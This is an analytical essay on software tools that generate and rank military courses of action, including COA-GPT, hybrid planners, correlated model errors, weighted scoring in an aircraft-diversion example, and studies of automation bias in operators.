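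The prompt assigned the model the role of a commander's assistant and required it to give every friendly unit one of two commands: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or engage a particular enemy unit. The doctrine consisted of a few sentences naming six forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. The prompt also required an explanation of why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others. These criteria are similar to the tests that NATO staffs apply, but the model's explanation is not an independent check. In the prompt's sample answer, one command was not among the two permitted, and an order for an aviation unit was mislabelled with an infantry unit's number.

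COA-GPT then showed a person the plan as a map with a short summary. The person could reply in ordinary language, and the model revised the plan until the person approved it. For the experiment, Goecks and Waytowich replaced this conversation with two fixed instructions, so every plan received the same feedback. The first was to have the friendly aircraft engage the enemy aircraft. The second was to assign the scout to one bridge and split most of the remaining force into two groups, each heading for enemy artillery.

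COA-GPT's plans were tested in a modified version of StarCraft II, with 16 friendly units against 17 hostile ones. The game's standard program controlled the hostile side, which held fixed positions apart from one aviation unit on a set patrol route. A plan gained 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each hostile unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed or withdrawn back across a bridge. Each version of COA-GPT produced five plans, and each plan ran ten times, for 50 runs per version.

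Goecks and Waytowich compared the results with previously published scores for two reinforcement-learning methods, one that learned from scratch and one that built its training programme from a single human demonstration. Each method had a version that received images and a version that received unit positions as numbers. The researchers also compared COA-GPT with a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard.

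Without feedback, the text version scored higher on average than all the reinforcement-learning programs, and the picture version scored about the same as they did. Feedback raised the scores and made them more consistent. The best version scored 3.4% below the human expert's average, although the expert's results varied more. COA-GPT produced a plan in seconds, whereas the method based on a human demonstration needed 112,000 simulated battles for training.

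COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, even after feedback, while destroying about as many enemy units as the other programs did. The human expert lost the fewest units and destroyed the most. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT did worse because it gave each unit one order at the start, while the expert and the learning programs could keep changing theirs. So the total score somewhat understates the quality of its opening plans. However, the fixed feedback contained good advice about this map, so the improvement shows that the model could follow useful instructions but is little evidence of how it would respond to a commander who was wrong.

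The scoring also hides differences that a commander would care about. A plan that destroys ten enemy units and loses six earns 40 points, as does one that destroys four and loses none. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian army officer, compares this scoring to the body counts the US used to measure progress in Vietnam. He also objects that the system assumes it knows the exact position of every unit and leaves out the confusion and false information of real war. Both objections are sound, because the experiment skipped collecting, reconciling, dating and weighting information and began with a perfect picture.

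The experiment also did not test a set of options. The system could in principle offer several, but the prompt asked for a single course of action each time, and the researchers scored each plan separately. The results are good evidence that a 2023 language model could write a playable opening plan from a complete description, but they do not show that it could give an operator a useful choice of plans.

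### When another program checks the draft

Later systems often divide the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The model can draft a plan, which the program checks against fixed limits. In the diversion, the model might send a fighter with 40 minutes of fuel to the larger base. The program adds the ten-minute reserve to the 35-minute flight, finds the aircraft five minutes short of fuel and returns that error to the model, which redrafts the plan. Alternatively, the model can turn the order into a goal and limits, and the program can use a mathematical search to find a solution. The arithmetic is then reliable, but an officer needs to check that the model translated the order correctly before trusting the answer.

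A checker can test a plan only against the limits someone has entered. If nobody entered how many aircraft the nearest airfield can park, a plan that sends too many there will pass. Repairs can also loop, when fixing a fuel problem creates a parking problem and fixing that brings back the fuel problem. After a fixed number of attempts, the tool should report that it found no workable plan rather than present its last draft as workable.

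Huang and colleagues built a fuller hybrid at Zhengzhou University. One part of their system searches for routes, a second estimates the likely results and losses, and a third writes the detailed plan. A rule-based checker returns errors for repair, and the finished plan runs in a two-dimensional simulator of air and ground combat. The simulated opponent reacts to the plan, using a language model the researchers trained to predict movements. Goecks and Waytowich had listed a more dynamic opponent as future work.

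Against a simpler opponent, the full system succeeded in 86% of runs, compared with 72% for a language model that wrote the whole plan in one step, and average losses fell from 2.28 to 1.33 platforms per run. Against the predicting opponent, its success rate dropped to 61%, still above the 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the four commercial or open models in the comparison. The weakest, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, succeeded in under 3% of runs on the same task, so the choice of language model matters a great deal.

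The rule-based checker's contribution is harder to judge because Huang and colleagues did not report a version that lacked only the checker. They did remove the route search, the estimates and the detailed planner in turn. Without the route search, success fell to 65%, below the single-step model's rate. This suggests that much of the benefit came from giving the language model a sound set of routes at the start.

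Their simulator, like the game in the COA-GPT experiment, supplied the exact positions of both sides, and the researchers trained the opponent on data from the same simulator. Gallitelli's complaint about perfect information therefore still applies, although later work has improved how systems draft plans, correct errors and simulate an opponent's resistance.

### A design for the whole process

Park and colleagues do address the earlier steps. In their architecture, separate models process images, speech, text and streams of sensor readings, and a fusion stage combines the results into a continuously updated map of enemy forces. Other programs overlay terrain and weather. The system then generates friendly and enemy options, plays them against each other in a simulation, and recommends a friendly option and gives the reasons.

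Observation rarely finds every enemy unit, so an AI model that has learned enemy doctrine estimates where the rest probably are, for example by placing artillery behind high ground. The map shows observed units with solid lines and estimated ones with dashed lines, so an operator can see which are guesses. But the simulation uses both kinds, and if it produces only a single score for each option, the operator can't see how much that score depends on guesses.

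The paper presents a design, with no working system, measurements or comparison with human planners, and leaves validation by simulation to future work. It claims that current AI can generate all possible courses of action, given good data on routes, forces and enemy positions, but supports this only with a simplified battalion example. The claim could be true of a small, fixed set of options, such as the 6,561 fighter assignments, but hardly of an open situation in which officers can invent new actions. The paper is a useful checklist of the parts such a system needs, but it doesn't show that they would work together.

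### How several options can share one mistake

Three options on a screen can all fail together if they share a mistaken assumption. Plans A and B for the fighters both use the nearest airfield, so a single outdated record of its runway would ruin both. Less visibly, all three plans might rely on the same weather report, or on the adversary waiting before it strikes again. Park and colleagues suggest that the same AI model could generate both the enemy's options and one's own, provided it has learned enemy doctrine. If the adversary then departs from its doctrine, every friendly option in the set may fail for the same reason.

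Language models tend to give similar answers to the same question, which adds to any problems caused by errors in the data. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes the significance of these scores. It found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8 because they answered the same question, and that better prompting reliably increased the measured variety. These findings weaken the case that models keep producing the same idea, but neither study measured whether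 the answers were wrong in the same way.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, put 529 estimation questions to 15 open models and collected about 2.5 million answers. They split each error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to the same question and a part specific to the individual answer. In the typical model, the shared part accounted for about 91% of the variation in error.

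A standard formula converts n repeated answers into an equivalent number of independent ones: n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), where r is the common share. With r at 0.906, thirty answers are worth 1.1 independent ones, and three are worth about 1.07. The formula is only a rough guide to option sets, because it applies to averaging numbers, whereas an operator picks one plan. The models were also fairly small. Still, the calculation shows that getting the same estimate again from a model adds little reassurance.

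Three rounds of debate among copies of the model reduced the spread of answers within a group by 93% but left their common error unchanged. An operator who saw only the final round would see near-unanimous advice that was no more accurate than before the debate.

Using different models helps less than expected because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. On one test, this happened well above the one-in-three rate expected by chance. More accurate models tended to agree more in their errors. On questions about Colombian law, the failing models picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the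 best single model.

The Colombian test also supports using several models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. A vote discards that answer when only a minority of models give it, but a tool that shows options can keep it, and an operator with good information may recognise it. The benefit depends on the software keeping conflicting answers when it narrows the candidates, and on the operator having time to examine them.

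Varying the tool's assumptions makes more sense than asking it for more drafts. It could produce one plan for the case where the nearest airfield is closed and another for the case where the tanker never arrives. A mathematical search could supply one candidate and a language model another, although both would still depend on the same fuel data. The tool can also list each plan's assumptions and mark those they all share. If the list includes "nearest runway open, last confirmed 50 minutes ago", the air battle manager knows to check the runway's status first.

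## Checking, scoring and narrowing the options

A tool may generate thousands of options, but an operator has time to read perhaps three. The software therefore has to discard almost all the options, and the operator rarely sees the rejected ones. An example of a slightly larger diversion, small enough to check by hand, shows how each step works.

Twelve aircraft have to leave a damaged base. Field A is 20 minutes away and has room for 8, field B is 35 minutes away with room for 6, and field C is 55 minutes away with room for all 12. Every aircraft has enough fuel to reach A or B with a reserve, but only four have enough for C. There are 531,441 ways to assign the individual aircraft to the three fields, or 91 if we count only how many go to each field. The label 8-4-0 means eight at A, four at B and none at C.

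### Removing what cannot work

Any split that sends more than four aircraft to C fails the feasibility check on fuel, which leaves 55 splits. The parking limits at A and B reduce that number to 25.

Staffs also screen options by hand. The US Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a guide for staff officers, lists five screening tests much like NATO's and includes legality and ethics under "suitable". Software can check parking far more easily than legality, so a plan that has passed the automatic check may not have passed all five tests.

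The guide also tells staffs to try to repair an option before they reject it over a minor problem. Software should do the same, because some limits are flexible. The fuel limit is physical, but "room for 8" may only mean eight marked parking stands, and the ground crew at A might fit a ninth aircraft on a taxiway. The split 9-3-0 would then have a mean flight time of 23.75 minutes, shorter than any of the 25 that passed. If the tool deletes 9-3-0 without showing it to anyone, nobody has a reason to call field A. A better tool keeps the near misses and shows which limit each one broke.

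### Removing what is worse on the stated aims

Suppose the commander wants to land the aircraft quickly but also wants few of them in one place, because a single strike could destroy everything parked there. The software measures these aims by mean flight time and the largest number of aircraft at any one field, and lower is better for both.

The split 8-3-1 has a mean flight time of 26.7 minutes and puts eight aircraft at A. The split 8-4-0 also puts eight at A, but takes only 25 minutes. On these two aims, there is no reason to choose 8-3-1. An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. Twenty of the 25 splits are dominated, which leaves five:

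| Split (A-B-C) | Mean flight time (minutes) | Most aircraft at one field | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 3 | Score at w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-4-0 | 25.00 | 8 | **33.00** | 49.00 | 65.00 |
| 7-5-0 | 26.25 | 7 | 33.25 | 47.25 | 61.25 |
| 6-6-0 | 27.50 | 6 | 33.50 | **45.50** | 57.50 |
| 5-5-2 | 32.08 | 5 | 37.08 | 47.08 | 57.08 |
| 4-4-4 | 36.67 | 4 | 40.67 | 48.67 | **56.67** |

This step needs no opinion about which aim matters more, but its result depends on which aims are listed. Suppose that only C has weapons to rearm the aircraft, and the commander wants as many aircraft there as possible. The split 8-3-1 is then no longer dominated, because it puts one aircraft at C and 8-4-0 puts none there. With this third aim, 19 of the 25 splits remain.

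The step removes fewer options when there are more aims. The same problem arose on a larger scale in *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning* (2009), a study of long-term defence planning, where conflicting aims left vast numbers of undominated options that needed further sorting. If a tool always gets down to a handful of options by dominance alone, its designers may have left out some aims.

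### The weight is a judgement about risk

To rank the five survivors, the software has to trade minutes against crowding. A simple way is to calculate a score for each split:

score = mean flight time + w × largest number at one field

The option with the lowest score is the best. The weight, w, is the number of extra minutes of mean flight time the commander would accept to have one fewer aircraft at the most crowded field.

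The 8-4-0 split wins when w is below 1.25, 6-6-0 wins when w is between 1.25 and about 4.58, and 4-4-4 wins when w is higher. These thresholds come from the distances. Moving one aircraft from A to B adds 15 minutes to its flight, or 1.25 minutes to the mean of all twelve. Once A and B have six each, B is full, so reducing the largest number at any field to five requires sending one aircraft from each to C. Together, those two moves add 55 minutes of flight time, or about 4.58 minutes to the mean.

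The value of w can't be calculated from data about the aircraft. Suppose an intelligence officer estimates the chance that the adversary will destroy everything at the most crowded field, and the commander decides that saving one aircraft is worth 50 minutes of mean flight time. Multiplying the two gives w. If the chance is 2%, w is 1 and the tool recommends 8-4-0. At 5%, w is 2.5 and it recommends 6-6-0, and at 10%, w is 5 and it recommends 4-4-4. The ranking therefore depends on a guess about the adversary, which the intelligence staff can defend, and on a decision about how much delay an aircraft is worth, which is the commander's to make.

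If the commander doesn't set the weight, a programmer will have set it, perhaps years earlier and for another kind of mission. In the planning course at Marine Corps University, the commander specifies the criteria, including the amount of risk, before the wargame begins. Doing this first makes it harder to adjust the weights until a favourite plan wins. Few commanders will want to pick a value for w, but most could answer "How much longer may they fly, on average, to have one fewer at the fullest field?" A tool can also report that 6-6-0 wins for any answer between 1.25 and 4.58 minutes, so the commander's answer doesn't have to be precise.

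A weighted sum can also keep a useful option from ever winning outright. Whatever the weight, the splits 7-5-0 and 5-5-2 can at best tie, and only at the two thresholds. But 8-4-0 fills every parking space at A and 6-6-0 fills every space at B, while 7-5-0 leaves one free at each. If a broken-down fuel truck may be blocking a space, 7-5-0 is the safest of the three, but a tool that shows only the winner will never recommend it.

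### Ranks, matrices and fuzzy judgements

Staffs often score options by rank instead, giving 1 to the best option on each criterion, 2 to the next and so on, then adding up the ranks. Each of the five splits gets 6 points this way, because their order for flight time is the reverse of their order for crowding. Doubling the weight on flight time makes 8-4-0 the winner, and doubling the weight on crowding makes it 4-4-4, so the compromise in the middle can't win in either case. Ranking discards the size of each difference, and the US Army guide warns that comparing plans on fuel and casualties in this way can make a gallon of fuel count as much as a casualty.

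The guide also describes a method that keeps the size of the differences between options. The best option on each criterion gets 100, the worst gets 0, and the rest fall in proportion between them. If both criteria count equally, 6-6-0 wins with 129 points. Equal weights set w at about 2.9, because the scaling treats the whole range of flight times (11.67 minutes) as equal to the whole range of crowding (four aircraft). Choosing equal weights is therefore a decision about risk too, and the resulting w can change when someone adds or removes an extreme option.

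People also get the arithmetic wrong. An article in Army Chemical Review (2016) gives an example in which two options tie when the criteria are unweighted. Doubling the more important criterion puts option A ahead, but option B wins if someone doubles the less important one by mistake. In April 2016, the US Army revised its staff manual, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), partly to correct errors in how to weight criteria.

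A sensitivity test, which changes the weights to see whether the winner changes, is a safeguard that takes little effort. Radovanović, Živković and Crnogorac (2025), in *Application of Decision-Making Support Model in the Operations Planning Process*, give a worked matrix with three options and ten criteria. Lower totals are better, and option 2 wins with 31 points against 37 and 40, although it comes last on air defence. Air defence has a weight of 1, while artillery and other fires have a weight of 4. If air defence were also weighted at 4, options 1 and 2 would tie at 40, and with any higher weight option 1 would win. So a commander who expects air attack should probably not accept option 2 just because it has the lowest total.

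Radovanović and colleagues propose a more careful way to derive the weights. Officers rank the criteria by importance, state how many times more important each is than the next, and then compare the first directly with the last. If this direct comparison differs by more than 10% from the ratio implied by their earlier answers, they revise their answers. The check catches inconsistency, but officers can be consistent and still give air defence too little weight.

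Fuzzy ranking uses ranges because experts rarely think in exact numbers. In *Fuzzy AHP Model for Courses of Action Comparison in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Ambtman, 2025), experts compare criteria two at a time, saying in words whether, for example, surprise matters more than simplicity, and by how much. The software turns each answer into a fuzzy number, with a lowest, a most likely and a highest value, then averages the experts' answers and calculates a weight for each criterion. The experts then compare the options in pairs on each criterion, and the software multiplies those results by the weights and adds them up for each option.

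Maathuis and Ambtman's model uses six criteria: simplicity, manoeuvre, security, surprise, stealth and proportionality, which is the balance between military advantage and expected harm to civilians. They tried it on one invented cyber operation to stop a drone attack on a president. Three experts, one of them a lawyer, considered interfering with the drone's controls, jamming the drone and cutting the capital's power. Each expert made 15 comparisons between pairs of criteria and another 15 between pairs of options. They compared the options on every criterion except proportionality, which a separate machine-learning model scored. Interfering with the drone's controls ranked first.

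This shows that the method runs and gives a plausible answer, but one invented case with no known right answer can't show that it ranks options better than a simple matrix. I also see a problem in the final step, which collapses the fuzzy numbers into one exact score for each option, so the commander doesn't see the uncertainty that the experts expressed. Keeping the range would be more useful. If a commander in the diversion answers "between one and three minutes", the tool should show both 8-4-0 and 6-6-0, because each wins for part of that range. If the answer is "between two and four", 6-6-0 wins throughout.

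The more serious problem is that proportionality is one weighted criterion among six, so a high score for surprise could offset excessive harm to civilians. Legal limits belong in the screening step, where an option that fails is rejected whatever its other merits.

### What one wrong fuel figure does

If w is 5, the tool recommends 4-4-4, which needs all four of the aircraft that can reach C. But if someone mistyped one of the four fuel figures and only three aircraft can get there, one pilot will run short of fuel on the way, and the score of 56.67 will not reflect the error.

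With the correct figure, 4-4-4 and six other splits would have failed the feasibility check. Of the eighteen left, 5-5-2 would have scored highest, at 57.08. The tool therefore gave first place, by 0.4 points, to a plan that may lose an aircraft. The opposite mistake is less dangerous but harder to notice. If the record shows three capable aircraft when there are four, the software deletes 4-4-4 at the first step, and the commander who most wants to spread the aircraft out never learns that it was possible.

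A yes-or-no check also doesn't show how uncertain its inputs are. If each of the four figures has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, all four aircraft reach C in 81% of cases. The 5-5-2 split needs only two of them, and both arrive in 90% of cases, but the check passes both plans alike. In practice the errors may not be independent, since an unexpected headwind would affect every aircraft flying to C. An operator could judge the risk better from a line such as "uses 4 of 4 capable aircraft; smallest fuel margin 3 minutes" than from the score.

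### Choosing options that differ

At w = 1, the three best-scoring options are 8-4-0, 7-5-0 and 6-6-0. They give an operator little choice, because each differs from the next by one aircraft and none uses field C. Fog over A and B would therefore ruin all three.

To enforce a minimum difference, the tool keeps the best plan, then goes down the list of surviving plans and skips any that are too similar to one it has already kept. If plans must differ in where they send at least two aircraft, the tool skips 7-5-0 and shows 8-4-0, 6-6-0 and 5-5-2.

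Counting the aircraft that change fields is only a rough measure of how much two plans differ, though. Both 8-4-0 and 5-5-2 are two aircraft away from 6-6-0, but only 5-5-2 opens a third field. A more useful rule would be to identify which single failure could ruin each plan and try to include a plan that survives it. In this example, no feasible plan avoids field A. B can take six aircraft and only four can reach C, so at least two must land at A. If A closes, at least two pilots would have nowhere to land, whichever plan the operator picked.

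The 2-6-4 split depends least on A. The software removed it earlier because it is slower than 6-6-0 and no less crowded. The software should still show it if A is likely enough to close, but neither of the two aims took that likelihood into account. A tool that can restore discarded options when the situation changes is safer than one that deletes them.

### Simulating the outcome

Arithmetic is enough for the diversion because the fields don't move. When an enemy can shoot back, the tool has to estimate each plan's outcome, usually by simulation. Wargaming by hand is slow. The US Army guide allows 30 to 45 minutes for setup, the same for the first turn and 30 minutes for each further turn, so three options with two turns each would take at least four and a half hours. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016), which describes an early planning aid called CADET,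 gives a typical range of two to eight hours for this stage.

Software can try far more plans. The prototype in *AI-enabled wargaming in the military decision making process* (2020) changes a plan, runs a combat simulation, checks whether the result improved and repeats. To save time, it considers only changes that fit military doctrine. *Game Theory and Prescriptive Analytics for Naval Wargaming Battle Management Aids* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2022) proposes a real-time version for naval officers that would also consider second- and third-order effects, but the proposal is a concept without a working tool.

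Park and colleagues note that security rules keep most technical details of such systems out of public view. A Swedish Defence Research Agency study, *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025), is unusually open and covers everything from generating plans to grouping them for display. It examines where a mechanised battalion should place its platoons to stop an enemy advancing across Rådmansö, a peninsula on Sweden's east coast. The researchers marked 14 areas, which they call boxes, along the enemy's routes. Sixteen platoons could occupy them in about 2 × 10^18 ways, far too many to simulate.

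The program begins with 256 placements spread evenly over the possibilities. It then creates new ones by moving a platoon in a good placement to another box, usually a nearby one, or by combining two good placements. It simulates each new placement and drops the worst one in the pool. With ten platoons and twelve processor cores, the program tested about 4,500 placements in 456 seconds on average, or about seven and a half minutes, which is quick enough for a battalion that has an hour to get into position.

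In the simulation, platoons travel between boxes and fight when they meet the enemy. Tables from a US Army school give each side's losses according to the balance of strength and the type of attack or defence. The fighting continues until one side falls below 30% of its original strength. Schubert and colleagues then score the result:

score = enemy strength remaining + 0.2 × own losses − 0.1 × enemy losses

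Lower is better. Seven platoons were the fewest that could stop the enemy's sixteen.

The two fixed weights reflect a judgement about risk, as w does. Destroying one more unit of enemy strength improves the score by 1.1, while losing one unit of the battalion's strength worsens it by 0.2. A plan's score therefore improves as long as the battalion loses fewer than 5.5 units of strength for each extra unit of enemy strength it destroys. That might be right for the last line of defence before a city, but a commander who needs the battalion again tomorrow would surely choose differently. Schubert and colleagues give their order of priorities but report no results for other weights.

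A single score can also hide a partial failure. The constant terms are dropped from the formula, and any score below zero counts as a victory. By my calculation, the score would still be below zero if one enemy infantry platoon got through at full strength, as long as about four of the defending platoons survived intact.

The best part of the design is how the program groups and displays plans after scoring them. Schubert and colleagues argue that a commander who sees only the top plan can only accept or reject it, and may end up ignoring the system. But the best few of several thousand plans would look nearly identical, so the program groups plans with similar placements and scores. It displays the ten best groups as circles, with similar groups close together. With seven platoons it formed 51 groups, only two of which contained a winning plan. This would show a commander how little room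 for error there was, which the top plan alone would not. With ten platoons there were 44 groups, and more of them contained winning plans.

The study did not test the display with officers, and it lists how the system and decision-maker interact among the open questions. The simulation omits terrain and weather. The enemy platoons follow routes from a 2003 exercise however the battle goes.

### How a simulator's errors become the ranking's errors

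The simulated enemy's inability to react is probably the simplification that matters most. In the top-scoring plan for seven platoons, five infantry platoons wait in box 12. A real enemy who discovered them might go round, but the simulated one drives straight in. The plan's score therefore reflects this weakness in the simulator as well as the plan's strength.

An error that affects all plans equally does not change their ranking. If a headwind adds five minutes to every flight in the diversion, for example, all the mean times rise by five minutes. But if only the flight to B takes five minutes longer than the software's estimate, and w is 1.5, the ranking is wrong. The tool recommends 6-6-0, with 36.5 points against 37 for 8-4-0. With the correct time, 8-4-0 would rank first, with 38.7 points against 39 for 6-6-0. The error changes the ranking because the two plans send different numbers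 of aircraft to B.

Searching through more plans finds better ones but makes this problem worse, because the plan with the highest score is more likely to be one the simulator overrated. Suppose 4,500 plans are equally good and each is scored with an independent random error. The top plan will look better than it is by about 3.6 times the typical error (one standard deviation). With only three plans, the figure is about 0.85. The effect would be smaller in a real tool, because similar plans tend to have similar errors, but it would still be present.

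The inputs to combat simulations can easily introduce such errors. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, pointed out that US doctrine had no formal method for estimating combat power, although those estimates strongly affect wargame results. The US Army guide calls comparisons of combat power "subjective at best". The Swedish simulation takes its speeds of advance from historical tables for whole divisions, which include a column for horse cavalry, and applies them to fights between platoons.

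One entry in its table of losses looks wrong. A well-prepared defender inflicts losses of 65% with twice the attacker's strength, only 30% with three times, and 60% with four times. The effect on the results may be small, since the simulation repeats each exchange until one side is beaten. But a search that tests thousands of placements may well find this dip and keep a platoon away from a fight where it would have helped. The officer would see an odd deployment with a good score and could easily mistake it for a clever idea.

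*Functional Categories of Support to Operations in Military Information Systems* (2010) warned that simulations need very high fidelity if they are to support live operations. Testers need to check whether a simulator meets that standard before anyone fields it, but the tool can also check its own ranking during use. The Swedish program tests about ten placements a second, so it could run the best plan from each of its ten groups against fifty other enemy routes in under a minute. A plan that does well on most of those routes deserves more trust than the one with the best score on a single route.

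## Presenting options so that the operator can really choose

A tool can compute a good short list and still leave the operator with little to decide. With eight fighters heading for the damaged base, the air battle manager could see either of these lists:

| List | Option | What would ruin it |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | 1. All eight land at the nearest airfield, lowest fuel first | That airfield closes |
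| | 2. All eight land there in pairs | That airfield closes |
| | 3. All eight land there from the opposite direction | That airfield closes |
| Different risks | A. All eight land at the nearest airfield | That airfield closes |
| | B. Five land there, and three fly on to the larger base to rearm | Either airfield closes |
| | C. A tanker refuels all eight, and they wait about two hours | The tanker is not where the map shows it, or the repairs overrun |

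With the near-copies, the air battle manager chooses only how the fighters land. Every option sends all of them to an airfield with no weapons, so the manager doesn't get to make that bigger decision. With the other list, the manager has to decide which risk to accept, and may have information the software lacks, such as a fault that the tanker's crew has just reported by radio. Both lists would meet a rule that every tool must show three options.

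### How a list can steer the choice

The usual argument for offering several options is that an operator given only one ends up judging the machine instead of the plan. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Arthur Holland Michel warns that when software merges many steps into one output, the person judges little besides whether to trust the system. Comparing three plans with different drawbacks makes the operator think about the aircraft again.

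The objection is that whoever composes the list has already made most of the choice. Fuel limits leave 864 ways to assign the eight fighters. If the screen shows three, the software has rejected the other 861 before the operator chooses. Holland Michel adds that people who let a system search for information or evaluate options lose their understanding of the full range. An operator who has only ever picked from three plans may be slow to think of another.

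A list can also steer the operator by including an option that nobody will pick. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) found that shoppers moved towards a product when a slightly worse version of it appeared beside it. A tactical list could do the same by including a version of plan A in which all eight fighters land ten minutes later. This would make plan A look good without adding any information about plans B and C. Later experiments often failed to find the effect with realistic products, so it may be weak on a military screen. A tool that removes dominated options, such as this one, avoids it anyway.

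A single recommendation would not be better, since it would steer the operator even more. But the number of options is a poor measure of how much choice the operator has. It is more useful to ask what would lead a competent officer to prefer each option. For landing in pairs, the answer would have nothing to do with where the fighters are most needed.

### What pilots did with a poor suggestion

The experiment closest to the diversion problem is more than thirty years old, but how people react to suggestions has probably changed less than the software. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten pilots could only sketch routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask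 for the shortest route within them. The last ten could do both, and the computer also suggested a route at the start of each case.

In one case, the computer's first suggestion was poor because it treated the weather forecast as certain and sent the flight between two severe thunderstorms that might have merged. Of the ten pilots who automatically received this suggestion, four chose that route, as did three of the ten who could ask for a suggestion and one of the ten who had to sketch their own route. A fuller report on the experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues' *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. That figure is correct, but the increase was from one pilot to four, and a gap at least that large would appear about 30% of the time even if the design made no difference.

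Nine of the ten pilots who were given automatic suggestions worked out more than one kind of route in detail, so they weren't simply accepting the computer's suggestion. Several went wrong when they drew a route to the west, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and then took the computer's eastern route without examining it as critically. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

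This resembles anchoring, in which a first number or proposal pulls later judgements towards it. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Layton and colleagues did not isolate anchoring from other causes, but a plan already on the screen has a similar advantage because it remains the default when the operator finds fault with every alternative.

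Removing the computer's suggestions would prevent some errors but cause others. In another case, four of the ten sketching pilots chose a southern route that took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel than the northern one. Three of the ten had never looked at the wind map. In the thunderstorm case, one sketching pilot drew a path around the entire storm that used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route.

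### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, or to overlook options or information missing from its output. An operator might pick a bad plan because it tops the list, or overlook a good plan that isn't on it. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it.

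*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military-themed experiment. The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person looked at partly hidden pictures of ten aircraft and judged whether each was friendly or hostile, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most trials, they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

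People with a middling background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. An estimated 25% did so at the peak, compared with 20% of those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% of those with the most. Skill at the task also mattered, as people who had got every practice picture wrong changed their answers over 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who had got them all right. These figures measure influence rather than error, because about half the advice was correct and changing an answer was often right.

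*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports results from 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in May 2025. It compares them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, where the picture showed enough to check the AI's advice, and civilians did so in 9.0%. The rates were 8.3% and 18.2% when counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for practice scores, attitudes to AI and other differences.

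That is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may help. But the training was not randomly assigned, and the civilians had answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the civilians, which is close to chance. The statistical analysis adjusts for this difference, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill.

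Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion is far more common than automation bias. This conclusion is doubtful because their count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to change. Each cadet had five easier trials, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier trials with AI advice in total, close to the 516 they count. If agreeing trials were included, the 45% figure is a poor measure of how often people reject good advice, and the reported rates for following wrong advice are too low.

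Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source of the advice was described as "extensively" tested as when it was described as still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the label had no connection with whether the advice was right. Since one line about testing influenced the cadets this much, a supplier should have to show that any such line on a display is true.

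Both surveys tested one recommendation on a question with two answers. They did not show anyone a list of plans.

### Experts who do not compare options

Experienced people often don't compare options. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders about 156 decisions they had made at fires. In over 80% of these, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what to do. The researchers found signs that the commander had compared options side by side in under 12%.

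In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, an expert notices cues that fit a known pattern, and a typical response comes to mind. The expert imagines carrying it out, then acts on it if it would work, adjusts it if it would nearly work, or considers the next response if it would fail. The expert aims to find one workable action quickly and may never think of a second one to compare it with.

An air battle manager with twenty years' experience may therefore have picked an airfield before the three plans appear. The most useful feature for that person could be a box for entering a plan, which the software then checks for fuel and parking. Layton's sketching pilots had something similar. A novice, or a staff with an hour to spare, would gain more from the side-by-side comparison.

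However, Klein's account of recognition relied largely on what commanders remembered, and people may recall a messy decision as a clean one. In 2009 he and Kahneman, who was much more sceptical of intuition, agreed that expert intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had plenty of feedback. Diverting aircraft in bad weather meets both conditions, but diverting them from a base under missile attack may not, because few officers have ever done it.

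### Choices on the screen

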